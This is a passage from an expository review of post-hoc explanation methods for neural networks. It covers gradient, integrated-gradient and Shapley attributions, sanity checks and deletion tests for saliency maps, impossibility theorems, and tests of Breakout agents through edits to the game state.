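# Explaining explanations: whether causal tests, second attributions and written summaries of saliency maps add understanding

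## Saliency maps and the layers built on them

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that mattered to a machine-learning model's output. For a photograph, it is a heatmap with bright patches where the pixels mattered most; for a sentence, it shades the words. Researchers use these maps because a neural network turns an image into a label through millions of multiplications, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone why it labelled a particular photograph "robin". A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation, which means an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. The model being explained is called the base model, to distinguish it from other models that serve as explainers.

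A feature attribution gives each input feature (such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income) a score for its contribution to one output. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a heatmap. The three main kinds of method for computing the scores use gradients, changes to the input, or a formula from game theory.

### How the scores come about

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described gradient saliency maps for image classifiers. They start from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Each pixel therefore gets the value $|\partial S_c/\partial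 I|$, where $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $I$ is the image (for a colour image, the largest value over the colour channels). A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map.

A gradient measures only the effect of a small change in the input, so it can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is therefore zero, and the gradient method gives no credit to the only feature.

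Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline: a reference input, such as a black image, that stands for the absence of features. It then sums each feature's gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the model's output as a function of its input, $x$ is the input and $x'$ the baseline, $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the values of feature $i$ in each, and $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the toy network, with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1, the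 full change in the output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calls. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one with certain desirable properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and offer four sets of conditions that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

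Perturbation methods need no derivatives, because they change part of the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph of a dog and noted the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball in the picture stayed visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". Fong and Vedaldi, in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used an optimiser to search for the smallest region whose blurring makes the score collapse. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", it picked the spoon rather than the jar of sauce. They then checked this by hand and found that blurring a box around the jar lowered the score from 0.610 to 0.351, while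 blurring a box around the spoon lowered it to 0.015. All such methods share a weakness, which is that the score may drop only because a photograph with a grey square or blurred patch looks like nothing in the training data.

The third kind comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff fairly among players. With features as the players, it is a feature's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which features can be added:

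$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is any group of features that leaves out feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the size of that group. $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, so the square bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ (the exclamation mark means a factorial, $3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1$). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built the SHAP method on this formula and proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the scores sum to the model's output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls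 when a change to the model makes its contribution larger or leaves it the same. Exact calculation requires the model's output for all $2^d$ possible groups, so software estimates the values by sampling.

A credit model cannot read an application with the income missing, so to treat income as absent, the program has to substitute something, such as a baseline value or an average over other applicants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes between choosing substitute values without regard to the rest of the application and choosing values that fit it. The two methods give the same scores only if the features are independent, which they rarely are in real data.

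These choices change the answer even when nobody has made a mistake. Sarpong and Commey take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients scores the features ½ and ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Changing the method while keeping the same baseline can also change the scores. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. Whichever feature comes second raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who are defending their own method, concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

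### What a further layer does

A map of this kind leaves a reader asking whether it is right and why it assigned the score where it did. A layered explanation takes the output of another explanation method as all or part of what it explains, and it may do any of five things.

A layer built on a saliency map may test the map. Fong and Vedaldi did this on a small scale when they used blurred boxes to check the map's result for the spoon against the model. It may decompose the map by tracing where a score came from. In the product $x_1 x_2$, each feature scores ½, but neither has any effect without the other, and one number per feature cannot express that. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) extends integrated gradients to such joint effects. It may summarise many maps, for instance by clustering thousands of them to find out whether the same corner of the picture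 is often highlighted. It may translate the map into words, as when a language model turns a table of SHAP scores for a refused loan into a paragraph for the applicant, which researchers call a narrative. Or it may model the network's parts causally, treating internal units or concepts (properties that people can name, such as "has a crest") as variables that affect one another.

Testing and causal modelling both rely on intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value and observing what changes, rather than observing which variables change together. Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, argue that the older explanation methods consider only correlations and so cannot show what a model would have done in a different situation. That is too strong for the grey square, because covering the dog's face is an intervention on the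 input, and the network's new output is an effect of it. But such an experiment doesn't show what would happen outside the model. For example, raising the income figure in a loan application tests how the model responds to that figure, not how a raise would affect the applicant's savings. Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, go further and hold that explainable AI can be complete only when seen through causality, which is more a research agenda than a finding.

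### Faithful to the model, or faithful to the map

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. On their account, a heatmap is a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and it can be false even if it looks convincing. Moraffah and colleagues likewise warn that judging maps by eye can mislead. Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a rule that predicts the model's responses, and measure its faithfulness by its prediction error. Faithfulness is harder to measure for other forms of explanation, because one first has to decide what the explanation claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that each proposed measure rests on an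 unstated assumption about what that claim is.

When one explanation is built on another, "faithfulness" can mean two things. Faithfulness to the model is how far an explanation's claims are true of the base model. Faithfulness to the layer below is how accurately a layer reports the explanation it was built on, whether or not that explanation is right. Work on narratives mostly measures the second, because it is easy to check. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a program compares the ranks, signs and values in a narrative with the SHAP table and, if all of them match, declares the narrative "100% faithful to the SHAP table". That verdict is accurate, but it doesn't establish that the narrative is faithful to the model. *How good is my story?* (2024), which checks narratives in a similar way, states the missing premise that agreement with the table amounts to agreement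 with the model if the table is itself fully faithful.

In an invented example, a model has 100 features, each of which pushes its output either up or down. A saliency map gets this direction, or sign, right for 80 features, and a narrative reports the map's signs correctly for 90. If the two kinds of error are independent, the map and the narrative are both right for 72 features (90% of 80). The narrative also gives the true sign for another 2, because a sign has only two values and misreporting a wrong one produces the right one. The narrative is therefore right about the model for 74% of the features.

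| Features out of 100 | Errors independent | Misreports all fall on signs the map had wrong | Misreports all fall on signs the map had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map right, narrative repeats it | 72 | 80 | 70 |
| Map right, narrative reverses it | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Map wrong, narrative repeats it | 18 | 10 | 20 |
| Map wrong, narrative reverses it | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| **Narrative right about the model** | **74** | **90** | **70** |

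Without independence, the answer can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and the two starting percentages don't determine where. There is reason to doubt independence. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) traces sign errors in narratives about German credit data mainly to values that sound bad for an applicant but have favourable SHAP scores, such as having no checking account. Such errors follow the language model's associations about borrowers. An error of this kind corrects the map if the map is wrong and the association matches the base model, but it makes the narrative wrong about the base model if the map is right. Only a comparison with the base model could distinguish the two cases.

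### Usefulness, and a test of understanding

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, although none of the maps would be faithful. Usefulness therefore has to be measured separately, by how much an explanation improves someone's ability to do something, such as predict outputs or find faults.

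The most common such measure is simulatability, which is how much better an observer predicts the model's outputs with the explanation than without it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured it in a controlled experiment with 32 trained undergraduates. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the model's output on an altered version of that input. Hase and Bansal measured accuracy before and after people saw explanations. They tested people on different examples from the ones they explained, because many explanations give the answer away. They also balanced the test examples between the model's correct and incorrect answers so that knowing the true label would not help.

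One of their conditions stacked methods by combining the explanations of four into a composite, which users rated among the best in quality. Users' accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points on film reviews and 0.3 points on income data, with margins of error above 10 points either way. The composite may have had a benefit too small for the study to detect, but the high ratings aren't evidence of one.

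Because human subjects are slow and expensive, researchers often use a language model as the observer instead. The comparison is the same, but the results can depend on which model is used. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five simulators of different strength to test language models' explanations of their own behaviour. After the explaining models had training meant to improve their explanations, those explanations helped the weak simulators and hurt the strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. A simulator can also bypass the explanation, as the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out, and a good score is then little evidence about the explanation.

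Counterfactual simulation also provides a working test of understanding, which is whether someone can correctly answer new what-if questions about the model. Philosophers require more than this for understanding. The questions must be new because anyone can repeat an answer that the explanation already contains. A fair test of a layered explanation compares its readers with people who have only the layer below. If people who see both the map and the narrative predict no better than people who see only the map, the narrative has added nothing to their understanding of the model, even if both groups do better than people who saw neither.

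Even before any such experiment, we can sort the layers by whether they run the base model again, and so gather new evidence, or only rework what the layer below contains. XRAI, a method that Sarpong and Commey describe, adds up integrated-gradients scores within each region of an image and divides by the region's area. This makes the picture easier to read but doesn't run the base model again. Integrated Hessians, which scores pairs of features, does run it again because it needs the model's second derivatives. A language model that receives only a SHAP table has just that table and its own training to draw on, so anything further it asserts about the base model is a guess, though possibly a good one.

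The difference matters most when the map is wrong. Fong and Vedaldi's boxes could have shown that the spoon was irrelevant, but averaging, clustering or rewriting a map doesn't test it in that way. Reworking maps can still teach a reader something. A pattern across ten thousand maps is invisible in any one of them, and a loan applicant may not understand a table of forty scores until someone puts it into sentences.

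## Tests of saliency maps, and tests of those tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a saliency map's appearance is weak evidence that the map is right. For years, people had usually judged maps by eye, so a map for a photograph of a bird seemed right if the bright patch lay on the bird. The paper compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no training data or classifier. The edge detector's pictures looked strikingly like the maps from some popular methods, and the edges could fall on the same parts of a photograph that a viewer would expect a classifier to use.

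### Scrambling the model and the labels

The first test replaces a classifier's weights with random numbers. The weights hold what the network learned in training, so a map that reflects this learning should change. Adebayo and colleagues computed a map for a trained network, randomised some or all of its weights, and computed the map for the same picture again. In the cascading version, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked down until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

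They used three measures to compare two maps. Spearman correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. They calculated it both with and without the signs of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and HOG compares the directions of local edges.

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on images of digits and clothes, then trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. They compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If someone randomly reassigned the diagnoses in a set of CT scans and a network retrained on them produced the same maps, the maps could not have explained anything about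 how scans relate to diagnoses.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight coarse regions. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. This gives crisp, attractive pictures, but they hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, failed too.

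With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline comes from the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the method's formula. With a black baseline, this factor is zero for every black pixel, so a white digit on a black background shows up as a digit whatever the gradients are.

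Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why edges appear in a gradient map of a one-layer convolutional network. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform patch of sky, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, the set of active ReLUs changes, so the value changes too, whether or not the weights have been trained.

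A map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network fails these tests. It can't help anyone debug the trained network, but it may still reflect the architecture, which shapes what even a random network responds to. Passing means even less, because a picture of random dots that changes every time would pass.

### The reply, and where the dispute stands

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) centre their reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, on that last point. They began with a test whose results contradicted those of the randomisation test. Using three image classifiers and 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that a map scored highest and recorded how far the classifier's output fell. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both did clearly better than the gradient or integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation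 had failed the randomisation test. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit. Most of these researchers had also co-written the paper that introduced LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their arguments can be checked independently.

One argument concerns SSIM. For each pair of patches $A$ and $B$ from two maps, it multiplies a fraction that compares their means by one that compares their patterns. The second fraction is

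$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

Cov is the covariance between the two patches, Var the variance of each, and $c$ a constant that depends on the range of pixel values. If one map is pure noise, the expected covariance is zero and the expected numerator is just $c$, so the fraction is close to zero when $c$ is small. The randomisation test counts low similarity as success, so noise scores close to the best possible. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues attribute the gradient's good results partly to this.

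Binder and colleagues also argue that a partly scrambled network keeps more of its behaviour than one might expect. If the intact early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether trained or random, so a correct map leaves the lake dark before and after the scrambling. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When they randomised a late layer in one such network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong. Strong signals also tend to survive random weights. If one of two equally large groups of units has activations ten times as strong as the other's, then by their formula the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of outweighing the stronger one in the next layer.

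These arguments explain why a good map may change little halfway down the cascade, but they explain less well why guided backpropagation changed so little at the end, where no trained layer remains. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that randomising a model should disturb its explanations. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a method's maps, but can't rank two methods that both pass.

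Earlier critics had found that the test's result depends on details of the set-up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried was sensitive to randomisation, except those that modify gradients during the backward pass, such as guided backpropagation. Binder and colleagues also cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly, which reports that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions.

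By 2026 the test is routine, but researchers have not settled on a similarity measure. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists the test among the standard measures of fidelity and allows any suitable measure of similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the cascade with unsigned rank correlation and HOG, and leaves some parts at their trained values throughout, including the attention projections of a vision transformer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the test's shortcomings and uses it as a "complementary diagnostic tool". It randomises the last three layers of a classifier and compares the maps that the SplitLRP method produces before and after. Rank correlation was about 1.00 and HOG similarity about 0.99, which looks like a clear failure, but SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56, which looks like a substantial change.

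*qZACH-ViT* (2026) contains a clearer example of the same problem. After full randomisation, the top tenth of patches in the model's built-in map had an overlap of only 0.109 with those in the original map, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which would suggest that the map had hardly changed. Smooth maps with no negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks lie, so the overlap is more useful to a reader who wants to know which patches mattered most.

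The most informative recent use of a randomised network is as a comparison for another test. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes. It disturbs the stop that the attribution ranked highest and counts how often the network's decision changes. In one design, the decision changed about 1.7 times as often in the trained network as in a random one, while in others it changed around 3.5 times as often or more. Part of the first design's apparent saliency therefore came from its architecture, which could not have been seen from the trained network's figures alone.

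### Removing what the map marks

The blurring experiment by Binder and colleagues is a deletion test. The tester removes pixels in the map's order, highest-ranked first, and runs the model after each step. A good map should make the score drop early. Suppose a classifier's score for "dog" starts at 0.9. It falls to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as the regions ranked highest by one map are removed, and to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 for another map. The averages, including the starting score, are 0.375 and 0.575, so the first map does better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map should make the score rise quickly.

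Both kinds of test run the base model again, but they share a weakness with the grey square in perturbation methods. The score may fall because the photograph has holes in it rather than because the dog is gone. Binder and colleagues used blur because it keeps the colours and makes the picture less strange, but they concede that the altered images are still partly implausible and that different ways of removing pixels give different results. They still prefer deletion to randomisation because it tests the trained model that people will use, rather than a randomised one that nobody would deploy. When experimenters control the program that draws the picture, as in a video game, they can avoid the holes by changing the scene itself.

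Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining as a remedy. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Because the training and test images are altered in the same way, a drop in accuracy must come from lost information rather than from unfamiliar images. Several widely used methods did no better in this test than removing pixels at random.

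The drawback is that the network being tested is no longer the one the map explained. For example, every X-ray in a set might have the hospital's mark in both the left and right corners, while the classifier relies only on the left one. A correct map would highlight the left corner. If the tester deleted that corner from every image and retrained, the new network could use the mark on the right, and accuracy wouldn't change. The correct map would then fail the test. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the answer, because the new network can learn that a dog-shaped grey patch means the image showed a dog. The test also requires another round of training for every method and every amount of deletion.

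So retraining measures how much information about the label the marked pixels hold that the other pixels lack, which is reasonable to want to know about a dataset. A deletion test with a plausible filling comes closer to measuring what a particular model relies on, despite the holes it makes in the image.

### When the methods and the metrics conflict

Good measures matter here because the methods often give different answers. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Some disagreement is expected, since the methods define importance differently. But a user who sees two different maps has to decide which to act on, and might hope a deletion test would settle it.

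In a study of delivery routes, *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* compared the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a baseline. Disturbing the stop that each method ranked highest changed the solver's decisions at similar rates, within 0.02 of each other when averaged over six variants of the solver. Yet the methods disagreed about which family of features mattered most. They therefore give different accounts of how the solver works, and the deletion scores are too close to favor any of them.

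Tomsett and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested the measures used to evaluate saliency maps. They treated a measure as psychologists treat a questionnaire, whose results are worth little if they change with the person who administers it or from one item to the next. They found that researchers calculated supposedly identical measures in different ways, which could affect the results considerably. The measures were also inconsistent from one image to another, so a method could score better on average without being the better choice for a particular image.

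Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built a tool named MetaQuantus to test measures systematically. Nobody has the correct explanation to compare a measure's result with, so they check two things that don't require it. A measure's result should hardly change when someone adds slight noise, and it should change a lot when someone severely disrupts the explanation or the model. A measure that fails either check is unreliable, but one that passes both may still track the wrong property. For example, a program that counted the edges in a heatmap could pass both checks without measuring faithfulness.

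Even a reliable measure doesn't establish what score is good enough. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviews fifteen surveys and finds eleven groups of criteria that researchers could in principle measure, but no threshold for an acceptable result on any of them. A researcher can therefore report that one method beats another without knowing whether either is fit for use.

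### Models with a known answer

The measures used to test saliency maps need testing too, and this could go on forever. One way to stop is to build a model whose workings are known. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, calls this the White Box Check. The tester trains a transparent model, applies the explanation method as if the model were opaque, and compares the explanation with how the model actually works. Some researchers instead use an opaque model on a task designed so that only one way of solving it should work. They then have to check that the model learned the intended solution, and the review recommends at least reporting the model's accuracy.

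Transparent models provide a reliable but narrow test. The simplest ones are linear, and most attribution methods give the right answer on those, so success there is little evidence that a method works on deep networks. Knowing the function also may not determine the right attribution. For example, the integrated-gradients scores for $x_1 x_2$ depend on the baseline. But a known function lets us answer any definite question about its outputs, such as whether the output rises if $x_1$ goes up by a tenth. A test needs a question of that kind to have a right answer.

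### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask how a model's output changes when one feature moves slightly up or down from its current value. For example, a loan applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a hospital wants to know whether a diagnosis would change if the watermark on an X-ray did. The theorems concern attempts to answer such questions from the attribution scores alone.

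The theorems apply to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the features' scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, as they do in integrated gradients. If the baseline is a set of inputs, the model's average output over that set replaces its output at the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorems don't cover it.

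Suppose two models use a single feature, which has a baseline of 0 and a value of 1 for the applicant. Both models output 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. The first rises in a straight line, while the second climbs to 1.5 at 0.75 and then falls to 0.5 at 1.25. A complete method has to give the feature a score of $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ in both cases, but a small increase in the feature helps the applicant under the first model and hurts them under the second. The gradient at the applicant's value differs between the models, at 1 for the first and −2 for the second.

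Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart, at any input. They need two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the small interval in question, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to bend freely outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can. To state the result, they treat the user's decision as a statistical test between two hypotheses, for example "raising this feature helps" and "raising it hurts". Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it holds, and sensitivity the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second one holds, each taken for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method and every rule for reading its scores,

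$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves ½ and ½, and always giving the same answer achieves 1 and 0. No way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better.

So a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect nearby. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, a conclusion the scores alone can't support.

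The theorem is about guarantees over all models in a class, and scores may do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For models of the form $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they show that under a condition on the baseline the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved single features by up to 10% of their range and compared the outputs with what one would expect from the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. On some of the five tabular datasets, the gradient and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, did much better. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a simple linear model around it. On the three image datasets, no method beat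 guessing by much. The tabular results are more informative, because the features in the image datasets were individual pixels and few people read a heatmap to learn what one pixel does.

Later authors often state the theorem too broadly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although integrated gradients and SHAP have both. Sarpong and Commey say it shows that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem doesn't imply that SHAP computes Shapley values wrongly, and it leaves open whether the scores are useful for other purposes, such as dividing up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. It also doesn't apply to someone who knows more about the model than the scores for one input.

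The proof does apply to some layered explanations. It covers any rule for turning the scores into an answer, including a language model that sees only one applicant's SHAP table. However well the language model writes, it can't guarantee doing better than a coin flip at predicting whether a higher income would help the applicant.

Caraker and colleagues prove a different result, about retraining. When two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, equally good models can rely on either. No ranking of the features can then be faithful to each model, stay the same when someone retrains with another random seed, and have no ties. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and propose averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models, which turns the unstable pairs into ties. A proof checker has verified the theorems, though it can't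 verify that the assumptions fit real data. Faithful maps of two models should differ if the models rely on different features, so the instability is not in itself a fault of the explanation. Averaging over 25 models also means that the result no longer describes the individual model that made a decision, such as turning down a loan.

For their own questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend skipping the attribution and running the model. To find out whether a feature matters near its present value, one tries random values nearby and checks whether the output moves by more than some amount $\varepsilon$. If the output can change no faster than $L$ times the change in the input, then $n$ tries within a distance $\delta$ never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with a probability of at least

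$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, an effect of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, the fraction is 0.4, and five tries detect the effect at least 92% of the time. For ten features that may act jointly, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance that one try succeeds drops to about $0.4^{10}$, or one in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% would then take roughly 20,000 runs. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so nobody can try every combination. The tester has to choose which changes to try, and can use a saliency map, even an unreliable one, to decide where to start.

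## Changing an Atari game to check what a saliency map seems to show

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used saliency maps to decide what to test, then ran the tests. They studied agents, programs that learn to play a video game by reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, collects points as reward, and adjusts a neural network to pick actions that earn more points. The network scores each possible action based on the picture on the screen, so the usual methods can produce a saliency map for any frame. But people who study agents mostly want to explain strategies that run over thousands of frames, which they describe in terms of tunnels and enemies rather than pixels.

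### What researchers had inferred from the maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency method, and found 11 that used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 claims. They always took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 of the claims (87%) they also inferred what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. They gave further experimental support for only three of the 46 (7%). In the appendix, 17 of the 46 claims come from one paper by Yang and colleagues, so the percentages describe the habits of a few research groups better than those of a whole field.

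All three tested claims held up. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that an agent had memorised positions in Ms. Pac-Man, so they put an extra pellet beside its usual route, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangle of enemy ships upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that an agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, had not learned to surface for air. They ran it several more times, and it mostly died of suffocation. Three successes are weak evidence about the other 43 claims, because researchers are more likely to publish a test that supported their claim.

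Some of the claims were too vague to test. One paper stated that the Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against this. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend stating such claims in three parts, any of which can be false while the others are true: a certain concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. In their main example, the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which leads it to aim the ball there.

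### Editing the picture and editing the game

Atrey and colleagues represent the process as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. The game has an internal state, such as the positions of the ball, the paddle and the bricks. A drawing function turns the state into pixels, the network turns the pixels into action scores, and the actions chosen over time make up the behaviour. A method that blurs or masks part of a frame intervenes on the pixels but leaves the state unchanged, so the picture no longer matches the game, and the drawing function could not have produced it. The network may respond strangely to such a frame, just as a classifier may to a photograph with a grey square on it.

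If the experimenter edits the game's state instead, the game draws the new picture. Moving the ball in memory moves it on the screen without leaving a smear or hole. Play can also continue from there, so the experimenter can watch what the agent does next.

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what changes along with the pixels. A distortion changes only the pixels. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game state but leaves the concept of interest intact, as when a wall of bricks is mirrored from left to right and still has a tunnel in it. A fat-hand intervention, a term from causal modelling, also disturbs something relevant that the experimenter meant to leave alone. Their example is teleporting the player to a new position.

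Changing pixels and changing the game's state are less distinct than the diagram suggests. Atrey and colleagues concede that someone could also move the bricks by carefully repainting the frame. The important distinction is whether the game could have produced the resulting image.

### A tunnel in another place

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, which provides versions of several Atari games whose state researchers can edit. They trained their agents with A2C, an algorithm in which one network learns both to choose actions and to estimate future reward. They made gradient maps (which they call Jacobian maps), perturbation maps by blurring small regions, and object maps by painting over whole objects in the background colour. They measured an object's salience as the average score in a box around it.

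In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers, and a popular account is that agents learn to dig tunnels and aim at them. Saliency maps seem to support this, because the tunnel lights up once it has been dug. If the agent has learned what a tunnel is, a tunnel somewhere else should light up in much the same way.

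When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left, the tunnel became less salient, and when they shifted them to the right, it became more salient. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The original pattern still did not return. They conclude that the salience depends heavily on location. They judged this from pictures, without a statistic, so the size of the difference is unclear.

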